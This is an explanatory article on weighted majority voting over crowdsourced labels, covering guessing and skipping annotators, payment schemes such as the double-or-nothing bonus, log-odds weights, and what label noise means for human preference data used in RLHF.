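# Weighted majority voting over crowd labels when some annotators guess, and what it means for human-feedback data

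## The labelling problem: noisy answers, skips and spammers

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people, usually strangers working online, to answer small questions about data, such as which animal a photograph shows or which of two paragraphs reads better. Their answers, called labels, are used to train and test machine-learning systems. Any one answer may be wrong, so an organiser often asks several people the same question and takes the majority answer. In a weighted majority vote, each person's answer has a weight, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. Weights are useful when some people are more accurate than others, especially when some answer at random just to get paid.

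### One picture, three questions

Suppose an organiser wants to know which of eight breeds a dog in a photograph is. Few people can name a breed on sight, but most can tell a large dog from a small one. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) used this to replace a choice among four breeds with two easy questions, one about the dog's size and one about the length of its nose. Adding a third question, about the ears, raises the number of breeds to eight, because three yes/no answers have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A Saluki, which is large and has a long nose and drop ears, is yes-yes-yes, and a wrong answer to any one of the questions would label it as another breed.

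In *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016) let annotators skip any question. Annotators are people paid to answer labelling questions, and the papers mostly call them "workers". A yes or a no is a *definitive answer*, a blank is a *skip*, and the "reject option" is the permission to skip. The motivating example is a crowd that transcribes speech in a language it does not know. Hindi distinguishes consonants by a puff of breath that Italian does not use, so an Italian speaker may be unable to hear the difference, and a skip is then more useful than a guess. In the dog example, an annotator might skip the third question because the ears are out of frame.

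Here is what seven annotators might send back for a photograph of a Saluki.

| Annotator | Large? | Long nose? | Drop ears? | Questions answered (n) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 3 | honest |
| B | yes | yes | skip | 2 | honest |
| C | yes | no | yes | 3 | honest |
| D | skip | yes | no | 2 | honest |
| E | skip | skip | skip | 0 | skip-all spammer |
| F | no | yes | no | 3 | answer-all spammer |
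| G | yes | no | no | 3 | answer-all spammer |

The organiser sees everything except the last column. An *honest annotator* answers when they think they know and skips otherwise, but can still be wrong, as C is about the nose. A *spammer* gives answers that do not depend on the question. In the basic model, a spammer who answers does so by tossing a coin, though real spammers also behave in other ways. *Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers* (Li and Varshney, 2017) divides spammers into those who guess at every question and those who skip every question, depending on which behaviour the pay scheme rewards. E's row could equally have come from an honest annotator who could make nothing of the photograph.

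Among these seven, the votes of A to D alone would identify the breed correctly, by 3–0 on size, 3–1 on the nose and 2–1 on the ears. Adding F and G leaves the majority correct on the first two questions, but turns the 2–1 on the ears into 2–3, so the Saluki is classified as another breed.

A few symbols make it possible to talk about crowds in general.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
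| W | number of annotators | 7 |
| N | number of questions each annotator receives | 3 |
| n | number of questions a given annotator answers | 0 to 3 |
| H | number of honest annotators | 4 |
| M_A | number of answer-all spammers | 2 |
| M_0 | number of skip-all spammers | 1 |
| m | skip rate: average chance that an honest annotator skips a question | about 0.17 (2 skips in 12) |
| μ | accuracy: average chance that an honest annotator's definitive answer is right | about 0.8 (8 right in 10) |

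The last two describe the whole pool of people the organiser could have hired, so four rows give only a rough estimate of them.

### Why a vote helps

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 why a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. In the modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty.

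Take annotators who are each right 70% of the time, and let nobody skip. A majority of five is right when three, four or all five are right, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

For 25 annotators, the same sum runs from 13 correct answers to 25. The breed is correct only if the answers to all three questions are correct, so the last column is the cube of the one before it.

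| Annotators | Majority right on one question | Right breed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 94.9% |

Most of the benefit is still to come at five. Even there, the crowd names the wrong breed about two times in five.

Adding two more honest annotators to the five can change the result only if the first five split 3–2 and both new annotators vote against the leading side. The five split 3–2 in favour of the wrong answer 13.2% of the time, and the new annotators correct the result if both are right, which has a 49% chance (0.7²). The five split 3–2 in favour of the right answer 30.9% of the time, and the new annotators overturn it if both are wrong, which has a 9% chance (0.3²). The two additions therefore correct the result in 6.5% of all cases and make it wrong in 2.8%, so the crowd of seven is right 87.4% of the time. If p is the chance that an annotator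 is right, adding two annotators corrects more results than it makes wrong exactly when p is above one half. When p is below one half, a larger crowd is less accurate.

The assumption of independent errors is the harder one to satisfy. Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistake because they look at the same photograph. If the dog faces the camera, its long nose looks short to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or even a noisy room, correlate people's errors even when they don't influence each other.

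Misleading items can greatly reduce a crowd's accuracy. Suppose four photographs in five are clear, and annotators are right about them 80% of the time, while the fifth is misleading and they are right about it only 30% of the time. Their average accuracy is 70%. If they were 70% accurate on every photograph, a majority vote of 25 people would be right 98.3% of the time. Instead, the crowd gets almost every clear photograph right and almost every misleading one wrong, for a total of 80.3%, and adding more people lowers the total towards 80%. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that for reasons like this, the claim that large groups are nearly certain to be right fails in almost all real applications, though the more modest claim that larger groups do better can still hold. Weighting annotators differently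 doesn't help when a photograph misleads them all equally.

### What guessers do to the count

A guesser violates the other assumption by the smallest possible amount, because the chance of a right answer is exactly one half. If two guessers join the earlier crowd of five, they overturn a 3–2 result when both vote with the minority, which happens one time in four. Correcting a quarter of the wrong 3–2 results adds 3.3 percentage points to the crowd's accuracy, but overturning a quarter of the right ones subtracts 7.7. Accuracy therefore falls from 83.7% to 79.3%, whereas two honest newcomers would have raised it to 87.4%.

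| Guessers added to five honest annotators | Majority right on one question | Right breed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 49.8% |
| 4 | 76.1% | 44.1% |
| 10 | 70.4% | 34.9% |

With ten guessers in the room the organiser pays fifteen people and gets roughly the accuracy of one honest annotator working alone. (A single guesser does exactly as much harm as two, if the organiser settles ties by tossing a coin. The coin is the second guesser.)

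Guessers don't bias the vote, because they choose the right answer as often as the wrong one. Five honest annotators give the right answer an average lead of two votes (3.5 to 1.5), and adding guessers doesn't change that average. But it does make the lead vary more. The standard deviation rises from 2.0 votes without guessers to 3.8 with ten, so a two-vote lead is easily lost. With 25 honest annotators, the lead averages ten votes, and the same ten guessers lower the majority vote's accuracy only from 98.3% to 96.2%. Spam therefore does the most harm where labels are few, which is usually where money is short.

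The obvious remedy is to give annotators different weights. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that when errors are independent, the best rule weights each voter by competence, and a plain majority is best only if all voters are equally competent. The best weight for an annotator who is right with probability p is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which is zero for a guesser.

The organiser does not know p, but can learn something about it by mixing in *gold questions*, whose answers the organiser already knows. If each annotator answers twenty gold questions, a guesser will get about ten right and an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.8 will get about sixteen. Li and colleagues object that it takes a large stock of gold questions to keep annotators from recognising them, and that people hire crowds in the first place because they lack the answers.

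### From sensors to human feedback

Engineers had already met much the same problem in sensor networks, where many cheap devices observe one event and each sends a short verdict to a fusion centre. The centre has to determine what happened even though some of the devices are faulty. In that field the log-odds weight is called the Chair–Varshney rule, and Pramod Varshney, one of the two engineers it is named after, also co-wrote the three crowd papers above. The mathematics carries over well to crowds, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that an engineer can establish how reliable a particular sensor is, whereas the members of a crowd are anonymous.

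Another version of the problem arises in medicine, when several clinicians assess the same patient and disagree. In the late 1970s, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene worked on a method that estimates each assessor's error rates without any known answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) counts the underlying model among the most influential in the field. The problem later arose in online piecework. Around 25,000 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied some 14 million labels for ImageNet, the picture collection behind much of the progress in computer vision. Such work typically pays per completed task, which makes guessing profitable.

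The problem returned with language models, because part of their training depends on people's judgments of quality. A *preference comparison* is a judgment of which of two AI responses is better. It resembles a yes/no label, but two careful people may disagree without either being mistaken, whereas Condorcet's theorem needs one option to be correct. Developers train a *reward model* on many such comparisons so that it can score any response in place of the people who made them. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains another model to produce responses that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF today as one part of a longer process. It follows training on example answers and is used alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check. RLHF is still the part used for style and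 for preferences that are hard to quantify, and Lambert notes that its data are noisier than those for the training on examples.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons to train agents in video games and simulated robotics tasks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour. They could also mark the two as equally good, or effectively skip the pair by saying that they couldn't compare the clips, in which case it was left out.

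Spammers have reportedly been paid for AI data work too. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an investigation by *Inc.* into Scale AI, a labelling company, and its work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish and machine-written text, and former contractors said many of them still got paid. Scale AI disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Much of the reported spam was written work rather than choices between two responses, so the case is weaker evidence of how many random votes reach a reward model.

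The useful measure for those random votes is the *flip rate*, the share of labels that are the reverse of what they should be. Experimenters often set it directly. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, for example, one of the simulated teachers reverses its choice with a fixed probability. If a share s of the labels comes from guessers and the rest are correct, the flip rate is s/2, because half of the guesses happen to be right. When Christiano and colleagues built their reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, which means a flip rate of 5% even on pairs where the better clip is obvious.

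## Deciding whether annotators may skip, and how to pay them

An organiser can keep some guesses out of the data by letting annotators leave a question blank. Whether this improves the vote depends on how much partial knowledge annotators have about the questions they skip, and on whether the pay gives them a reason to skip.

### What a blank is worth

A right answer counts as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a blank as 0, so the majority is right when the total is positive. An honest annotator skips with probability m and answers correctly with probability μ when not skipping, which adds (1−m)(2μ−1) to the total on average. If the organiser forbids skipping and annotators toss a coin wherever they would have left a blank, the average stays the same but the total is noisier, as with added guessers, because every annotator now moves it by a full vote on every question. The squared average vote divided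 by the average squared vote measures how much each annotator contributes to a large crowd.

| Rule | Squared signal per annotator, relative to noise |
|---|---|
| Forced answers, coin tosses in place of skips | (1−m)²(2μ−1)² |
| Blanks allowed | (1−m)(2μ−1)² |

The large-crowd formula of Li and colleagues also gives the lower expression when there is a single question. Allowing blanks is better by a factor of 1/(1−m), so at m = 0.5 letting annotators skip helps about as much as doubling the crowd. For example, with m = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, a crowd of 25 is right about 90% of the time if everyone must answer and about 97% if they may skip. Without skipping, it would take about 54 people to reach the same accuracy.

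In simulations with eight classes, Li and colleagues also found a large advantage for skipping, but they compared forced answers under a plain majority with blanks under a weighted vote, so the advantage is partly due to the weights. (Their large-crowd formula for the forced majority seems to contain a misprint. It squares W, the number of annotators, where the square belongs on 2l−1, with l standing for the accuracy of forced answers.)

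### When forcing wins

People who would rather skip often know something. Let q be the chance that an annotator would be right, if forced, on the questions they would have skipped. Forced answers then have an average accuracy of (1−m)μ + mq, and comparing the two signals again shows that forcing wins when

2q − 1 > (2μ − 1) × √(1−m) / (1 + √(1−m)).

At m = 0.5 and μ = 0.75 the right-hand side is 0.207, so the break-even value of q is about 60%.

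| Skip rate m | Break-even q if μ = 0.75 | Break-even q if μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 60% |

When skips are rare, the break-even accuracy is almost exactly halfway between 50% and the accuracy of the other answers. An answer therefore improves an unweighted vote if its edge over a coin toss is more than half the average edge of the answers already in it. If annotators know their own chances of being right, and those chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the best instruction is to skip below 67%. Compared with forcing everyone to answer, this improves the vote as much as adding about 19% more annotators. The gain is much smaller than the doubling above because most of the skipped questions were not pure guesses. If the organiser sets the threshold above 81%, the vote is worse than if nobody could skip.

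Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, studied this trade-off for an organiser who pays as much for a blank as for a label. If T is the confidence at which annotators start to answer, the main term in their bound on the cost is one divided by the product of (2T−1)² and the share of people who answer. Their proposed algorithm tries different thresholds and picks the one with the largest product. But the product treats every answer as only as accurate as the threshold, so it favours high thresholds too much. In the evenly spread crowd it peaks at T = 0.83, where the vote is already slightly worse than with no skipping. In their own tests, the option to skip reduced the number of people needed, and helped most when abilities varied most. Those crowds were synthetic and had an average accuracy of 52%, so skipping could remove a lot of guesses.

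### Double or nothing

Adding a "not sure" button may change little if the pay still rewards guessing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a bonus that makes skipping the better choice whenever an annotator's confidence is below a threshold T.

1. The organiser mixes gold questions in among the others, and annotators can't tell which they are.
2. The bonus starts at the top bonus multiplied by T once for each gold question.
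3. Each right answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, each skip by 1, and each error by 0.
4. The organiser adds any fixed fee on top.

If T is one half, every right answer doubles the bonus, which explains the name. With T = 0.75, three gold questions and a top bonus of one dollar, the bonus starts at 0.75³ dollars, or about 42 cents.

| Result on the three gold questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
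| Three right | $1.00 |
| Two right, one skipped | $0.75 |
| One right, two skipped | $0.56 |
| All three skipped | $0.42 |
| Any error | nothing |

If an annotator is right with probability p, answering a question multiplies their expected bonus by p/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore increases the expected bonus if and only if p is above T. Someone who guesses on every question has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three gold questions right, and so earns 12.5 cents on average.

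Shah and Zhou's "no-free-lunch" axiom requires only that an annotator whose attempted gold answers are *all* wrong gets the minimum payment. They prove that the multiplicative rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom and also gives annotators the right reason to skip or answer. The seemingly harsh penalty of losing everything over a single error therefore follows from a much milder condition.

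An annotator whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so T × (pay if right) + (1−T) × (pay if wrong) must equal the pay for a skip, whatever happened on the other gold questions. Suppose there are two gold questions and the annotator gets one wrong. If they skip the other, their only attempted answer is wrong, and the axiom sets the bonus to zero. The weighted average of the bonuses for answering it right and wrong must then also be zero. Since a bonus can't be negative, it is zero even if the other answer is right. One error therefore reduces the whole bonus to zero, and when there are no errors, the same equation means a right answer pays 1/T times as much as a skip.

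Shah and Zhou show that no payment rule can give everyone the right incentive while paying no bonus to people who skip everything. An annotator who is below the threshold on every question should skip them all, but if that earns nothing, guessing is more attractive because it has some chance of a reward. Such a rule is impossible even if every annotator knows at least one answer, unless all the questions are gold, which would leave nothing to label. An organiser can still keep the payment small. Among all rules with the right incentives, the multiplicative one pays the least to someone who skips every gold question, and also to someone who guesses at any number of them. An additive bonus with the same threshold, which pays a third of a dollar for each right answer and three quarters of that for each skip, would give 75 cents to someone who skips everything and an average of 50 cents to someone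 who guesses everything.

The scheme does less to reward effort. An annotator who studies every picture and is 80% sure of each answer earns 51 cents on average, only nine cents more than someone who skips them all without looking, and has a 49% chance of getting no bonus. With ten gold questions, the careful annotator would earn almost twice as much as the skipper on average (10.7 cents against 5.6) but would get nothing 89% of the time. Shah and Zhou reply that such tasks last minutes and people do tens or hundreds a day, so their earnings soon average out.

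The proof that the incentives are right also assumes that an annotator's chances of being right on different questions are independent. Suppose an annotator is 70% sure of having understood the instructions, and will get every question right if they have and every question wrong if they haven't. They would earn 70 cents on average by answering all three gold questions and 42 cents by skipping them, so they will answer, even though 70% is below the threshold.

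Ding and Zhou suggest an additive payment that needs no gold questions. A skip earns T, an answer that agrees with the crowd's final label earns 1, and any other answer earns nothing. This gives the right incentive only if the final label is correct. On a misleading photograph, it pays people to repeat the common mistake. Someone who skips every question also still earns a fraction T of the maximum payment.

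### The trials on Mechanical Turk

Between June and October 2013, Shah and Zhou tested their bonus on nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Annotators had to recognise the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, flags, textures and heads of government, or transcribe number plates, blurred text and short audio clips. Each task ran in three versions. The ordinary version paid a fixed sum for each correct gold answer and did not allow skipping. The second allowed skipping and paid the multiplicative bonus, and the third also asked for a confidence level. Each version of each task had 35 annotators, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. All annotators had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, which would have excluded many careless spammers.

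In the versions with skipping, people got a much smaller share of their answers wrong, for similar or lower total pay. Since these versions also produced fewer answers, it is fairer to compare the final labels. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 annotators at random and took the majority answer. The skipping version usually had a lower error rate than the ordinary version, and in many cases the rate was half as high or less.

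Because the ordinary version lacked both the skip button and the new bonus, the trial can't separate their effects. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They do not expect people who see a payment rule for a few minutes, with at most a few dollars at stake, to understand it fully, and they doubt that moderately different sums would have changed the results much. They think the incentive matters in the long run, once people have had time to look for ways to game the system. The trials are therefore fair evidence that the skip button and bonus together can improve labels, but weak evidence that people responded to the bonus as the theory predicts. Only the bridge task was a yes/no question, with a threshold of two thirds. The other eight tasks had thresholds of one half or one third.

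In a later comparison, *Millionaire* (2018), skip-based pay produced very few wrong answers on a set of speech clips because most people skipped the difficult clips and answered several easy ones. A rival scheme that offered hints yielded more correct answers on all three tasks. An organiser who needs a label for every item should therefore count the answers per item as well as the errors, since the hard items may have almost no votes. Skipped answers still help identify these items, which Shah and Zhou suggest sending to an expert or to more annotators.

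In the third version of the Turk tasks, which asked for confidence levels, answers that people marked as more certain were more often right, as expected. Yet in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017), Li and Varshney advise organisers to offer a skip and not ask for confidence. Their conclusion depends on how they use the ratings. Their voting rule gives each annotator one weight, based on the number of questions answered, and uses the ratings only to estimate the crowd's average accuracy. That estimate is poor because people round their ratings to a few levels. A rule that gave a person's doubtful answers less weight than their sure ones could still benefit from the ratings.

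### What a spammer does with the offer

A spammer who tosses a coin multiplies the expected bonus by 1/(2T) with every gold question answered. That factor is the same for each question, so a spammer who maximises expected pay answers everything if T is below one half and skips everything if T is above it, as Geng, Li and Varshney (2019) show in *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers*. With T = 0.75 and three gold questions, the expected bonus is 42 cents for no guesses, 28 cents for one, 19 cents for two and 12.5 cents for three.

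For yes/no questions, a sensible threshold is always above one half, because random guessing is right half the time. The multiplicative bonus should therefore turn spammers who answer every question into spammers who skip every question, who cost money but add no votes.

The calculation assumes that a guess is right half the time, but a spammer may be able to do better without reading anything. If 80% of the correct answers are "no", someone who always answers "no" earns 51 cents on average from the three gold questions, the same as the careful annotator above, and has no reason to skip. An organiser can prevent this by choosing gold questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, provided that spammers can't recognise them. Real tasks can have unbalanced answers. Shah and Zhou mention that in their task on heads of government, one of the four options was never correct and another was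 correct for only three of the 20 names.

### When annotators fear losses

People do not treat gambles as the expected-pay calculation assumes. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, describes people who feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and who misjudge probabilities. Geng and colleagues apply it to the multiplicative bonus. An annotator who answers can gain (1/T − 1) times the current expected bonus or lose all of it. With β for the extra weight of losses, δ for the way larger sums matter less and less, and α for the distortion of probabilities, their Theorem 1 has an annotator with confidence t answer when

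t/(1−t) > (βT/(1−T))^(δ/α).

If all three parameters equal 1, this reduces to t > T. The averages they take from earlier experiments are β = 2.25, δ = 0.88 and α = 0.69, and these change the outcome a great deal. An organiser who sets T = 0.75 would get answers only from people who are at least 92% sure. To get answers from people who are about 75% sure, the organiser should set T near one half, which is the literal double-or-nothing offer. (The value function that Geng and colleagues start from actually gives β the exponent 1/α, not δ/α. Correcting this moves the figures here by less than three percentage points.)

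Geng and colleagues derive a corollary for spammers by setting t = 1/2, but the printed inequality is reversed. As printed, spammers answer everything if T is above 1/(β+1). Substituting t = 1/2 into Theorem 1 makes the left side equal 1, so answering is worthwhile only if βT < 1−T, which means T must be below 1/(β+1). The case without loss aversion (β = 1) confirms the correction, because spammers then answer everything if T is below one half, which agrees with the paper's own result for rational spammers.

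With the correction, the dividing line at β = 2.25 is about 0.31, so the model now predicts that loss-averse spammers are even less inclined to guess than rational ones. At any threshold above one half, both kinds skip everything. Loss aversion therefore can't explain why a crowd paid in this way would still contain answer-all spammers. Better explanations are that some people ignore the instructions and others have found that always giving the same answer pays. Geng and colleagues assume a mixture of both types of spammer because nobody can measure β for anonymous people, and that assumption is reasonable whichever direction the inequality takes.

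For honest annotators, the size of the effect depends on whether they regard the starting bonus as already theirs. The model assumes that they do. If they see it as still to be won, every outcome is a gain or nothing, and β drops out. The wording of the instructions probably matters. The bridge task's instructions told annotators that they "start with 5.9 cents of bonus", which encourages them to see an error as losing money. Geng and colleagues tested the model only in simulation. With 30 simulated annotators and T = 0.6, accuracy first rose and then fell as loss aversion increased, so some extra caution helped.

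### Do people skip the right questions?

All of this depends on annotators recognizing when they don't know the answer. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which annotators' confidence was usually reliable, and others in which unskilled annotators overestimated themselves. If the least skilled annotators are also the least aware of it, they will submit wrong labels while good annotators skip the items they doubt.

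Recent field data allow a partial check. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired people on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to sort three kinds of text, 3,000 of each, into four or six categories, and told them to enter 0 if unsure. Before paying, they checked that every entry was a valid category or a 0, so errors had no stated effect on pay.

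| Texts | Annotators | Average accuracy (± spread) | Average share skipped (± spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 10 | 74% ± 20 | 3.4% ± 4.3 |
| Consumer complaints | 10 | 79% ± 10 | 7.9% ± 7.2 |
| Film plots | 9 | 57% ± 24 | 3.0% ± 4.0 |

People skipped least on the film plots, where they were wrong most often. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreement, because a film can be both a comedy and a drama. Even so, a skip rate of 3% with an error rate above 40% suggests that a free "not sure" option removes only a small part of the doubtful answers. Every annotator was wrong on 89 of the news articles, so no majority vote could have recovered the right category.

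Within one kind of text, annotators did skip harder items more often. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) re-examined the consumer complaints and ranked them by how uncertain a trained classifier was about each. Annotators answered 97% of the easiest tenth and 83% of the hardest tenth. Individual annotators answered between about 75% and 97% of the complaints.

Neither paper shows whether the annotators who answered 97% were more accurate than those who answered 75% or just more confident, because neither reports both accuracy and skipping for each person. The second paper replaced every answer with the correct category to study the skips alone. Totakura and colleagues have published the annotations, so others can make the comparison, but ten people per set of texts are too few to settle it.

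Some evidence suggests that skipping also varies with gender and region. In *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how people in different cultures judge offensive text, men chose "I don't understand" for 3% of the items on average and women for 5%. The rate was 6% in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, but 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the group of countries around China. These groups may differ in how well they understood the items, or in how readily they admit confusion. If they differ in how readily they admit confusion, a vote that gives more weight to people who answer more questions would partly reward self-assurance.

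## Setting the weights when each annotator's accuracy is known

Log-odds weights are the optimal way to count annotators' votes if the organiser knows how accurate each annotator is, the annotators' errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Few organisers know this much about their annotators, but the result these weights give is the best any other rule could achieve.

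### From Bayes' theorem to a weighted vote

Suppose the question is whether a dog has drop ears, and the odds of "yes" start out even. By Bayes' theorem, the organiser multiplies these odds by a factor for each answer. The factor is the chance of getting that answer if the ears do drop, divided by the chance of getting it if they don't. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 answers yes with probability 0.9 if the ears drop and 0.1 if they don't, so their yes multiplies the odds by 9 and their no divides them by 9. For an annotator with accuracy p, a yes multiplies the odds by p/(1−p) and a no divides them by the same amount. If the annotators' errors are independent, the organiser can multiply all their factors together.

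Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of yes = (sum of log(p/(1−p)) over the yes votes) − (the same sum over the no votes).

If the total is positive, yes is the more probable answer. This rule is a weighted majority vote with the log-odds as weights. Because it always chooses the more probable answer, no other way of combining the votes has a lower chance of error under these assumptions.

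| Accuracy p | Factor p/(1−p) | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

Several people discovered the rule separately. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), a paper on groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the department heads who manage a firm. Shapley and Grofman applied it to democratic theory in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Shapley had proved it in 1979 and learned only later that researchers in pattern recognition already had the theorem. In sensor fusion, the rule dates to Chair and Varshney's *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986).

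Because a guesser's weight is zero, leaving guessers in the crowd does not harm the vote. An annotator who is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because they misread the instructions and swapped yes and no, has a negative weight and is exactly as useful as one who is right 70% of the time. Romaniega Sancho (2021) points out in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a negative weight amounts to reversing the person's vote. That would be hard to defend in an election, but it is fine with labels, as long as the annotator really is wrong that often.

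A skip adds nothing to the total if the annotator is equally likely to skip whichever answer is correct. Li and colleagues' derivation relies on this condition when it cancels the chance of skipping from both halves of the ratio. Suppose an annotator who is asked whether pictures contain a dog skips 10% of those with dogs but 30% of those without, because it is harder to be sure that nothing is there. A skip is then three times as likely when there is no dog, so it should count as a vote for "no" with a weight of 1.10. Any "yes" or "no" from this annotator should also move the total 0.25 towards "yes", because the annotator answers more often when there is a dog.

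### Five annotators

Take five annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The last two are guessers. The first three are all right 44.1% of the time, exactly two of them are right 42.7% of the time, and exactly one is right 12.3% of the time. In a simple majority of five, three right answers are enough whatever the guessers do, two need at least one guesser to be right (a 75% chance), and one needs both (25%). The majority is therefore right with probability

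0.441 + 0.75 × 0.427 + 0.25 × 0.123 = 0.792.

| Rule | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of all five | 79.2% |
| Simple majority without the two guessers | 86.8% |
| Log-odds vote | 90.0% |

The log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.85, 0.85, 0 and 0. The best annotator outweighs the two 0.7 annotators together, 2.20 to 1.69, so the log-odds vote always matches the best annotator's answer. It differs from the majority of three only when the two 0.7 annotators both disagree with the best one, which happens on 13% of questions. That 13% consists of 8.1% where the best annotator is right and 4.9% where the other two are right, which accounts for the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the two rules.

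The weighted total also shows how sure the organiser can be of the answer. If all three annotators agree, the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of their answer. If the best annotator disagrees with the other two, the odds are only 81 to 49 in favour of the best annotator's answer, a probability of about 62%. Money for another opinion is better spent on questions with this kind of split.

A third annotator with an accuracy of 0.7 would change the outcome, because three of them together have a weight of 2.54 and can overrule the best annotator. The vote would then be right 91% of the time. In Shapley and Grofman's own example, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the best member alone is right 90% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%, but the weighted vote reaches 92.7%. The two strong members decide when they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't. (The weights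 they print are base-ten logarithms although the text calls them natural ones, which is harmless because only the ratios matter.)

Shapley and Grofman found it counterintuitive that a person's weight depends only on that person's accuracy, not on who else is voting. A person's influence on the result does depend on the others. If three people have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the most accurate one decides every question. If the least accurate improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, even though the other two people's weights stay the same.

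### When yes and no are not symmetrical

If the probability that the correct answer is yes is θ rather than one half before any votes are counted, the organiser adds log(θ/(1−θ)) to the total and leaves the annotators' weights unchanged. With θ = 0.2 this term is −1.39. A lone yes from an annotator with an accuracy of 0.7 is then not enough to choose yes, because it raises the probability only to 37%, while a lone yes from the 0.9 annotator raises it to 69%. Shapley and Grofman describe the extra term as a requirement for a special majority, and would also use one where a group has reason to prefer one outcome, for example if it does not want to amend its constitution often.

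Annotators may also be better at recognising one answer than the other. Let ψ be the chance that an annotator answers yes when yes is correct, and η the chance that they answer no when no is correct. As Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, show, each annotator then needs two weights:

weight of a yes = log(ψ/(1−η)), weight of a no = log(η/(1−ψ)).

An annotator who often sees dogs that aren't there might have ψ = 0.95 and η = 0.6. Their no has a weight of 2.48 and their yes only 0.86, because they rarely answer no by mistake.

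The two-weight version also gives zero weight to spammers who always give the same answer. If 80% of the correct answers are "no", someone who always answers "no" looks 80% accurate, and the single-weight rule gives them a weight of 1.39. With two weights, ψ = 0 and η = 1, so their "no" has a weight of log(1/1) = 0. Both weights are also zero for anyone who is equally likely to answer "yes" whatever the truth is, since then ψ = 1−η. Organisers whose questions have unbalanced answers should therefore estimate the two rates separately, which takes enough gold questions with each correct answer.

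Sometimes the organiser doesn't know θ but can say how many false positives are tolerable. For this case, Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, keep the same weights and move the threshold that the total must pass. In one of their examples, four sensors each detect a target 95% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If two alarms out of four are enough, the system detects 99.95% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Requiring three alarms would lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.05%, but it would also lower the detection rate to 98.6%.

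### How fast the error falls

The chance of error of a log-odds vote has no simple formula when accuracies differ, but Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, bound it with a single number, the *committee potential*:

Φ = Σ (p − ½) · log(p/(1−p)).

The error is at most exp(−Φ/2) and at least 0.75/(1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)), where Φ is the crowd's potential. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 adds 0.88 to the potential, one with 0.7 adds 0.17, and a guesser adds nothing. Doubling a crowd without changing its mix of accuracies doubles the potential, which squares the upper bound, so a bound of 12% becomes 1.4%.

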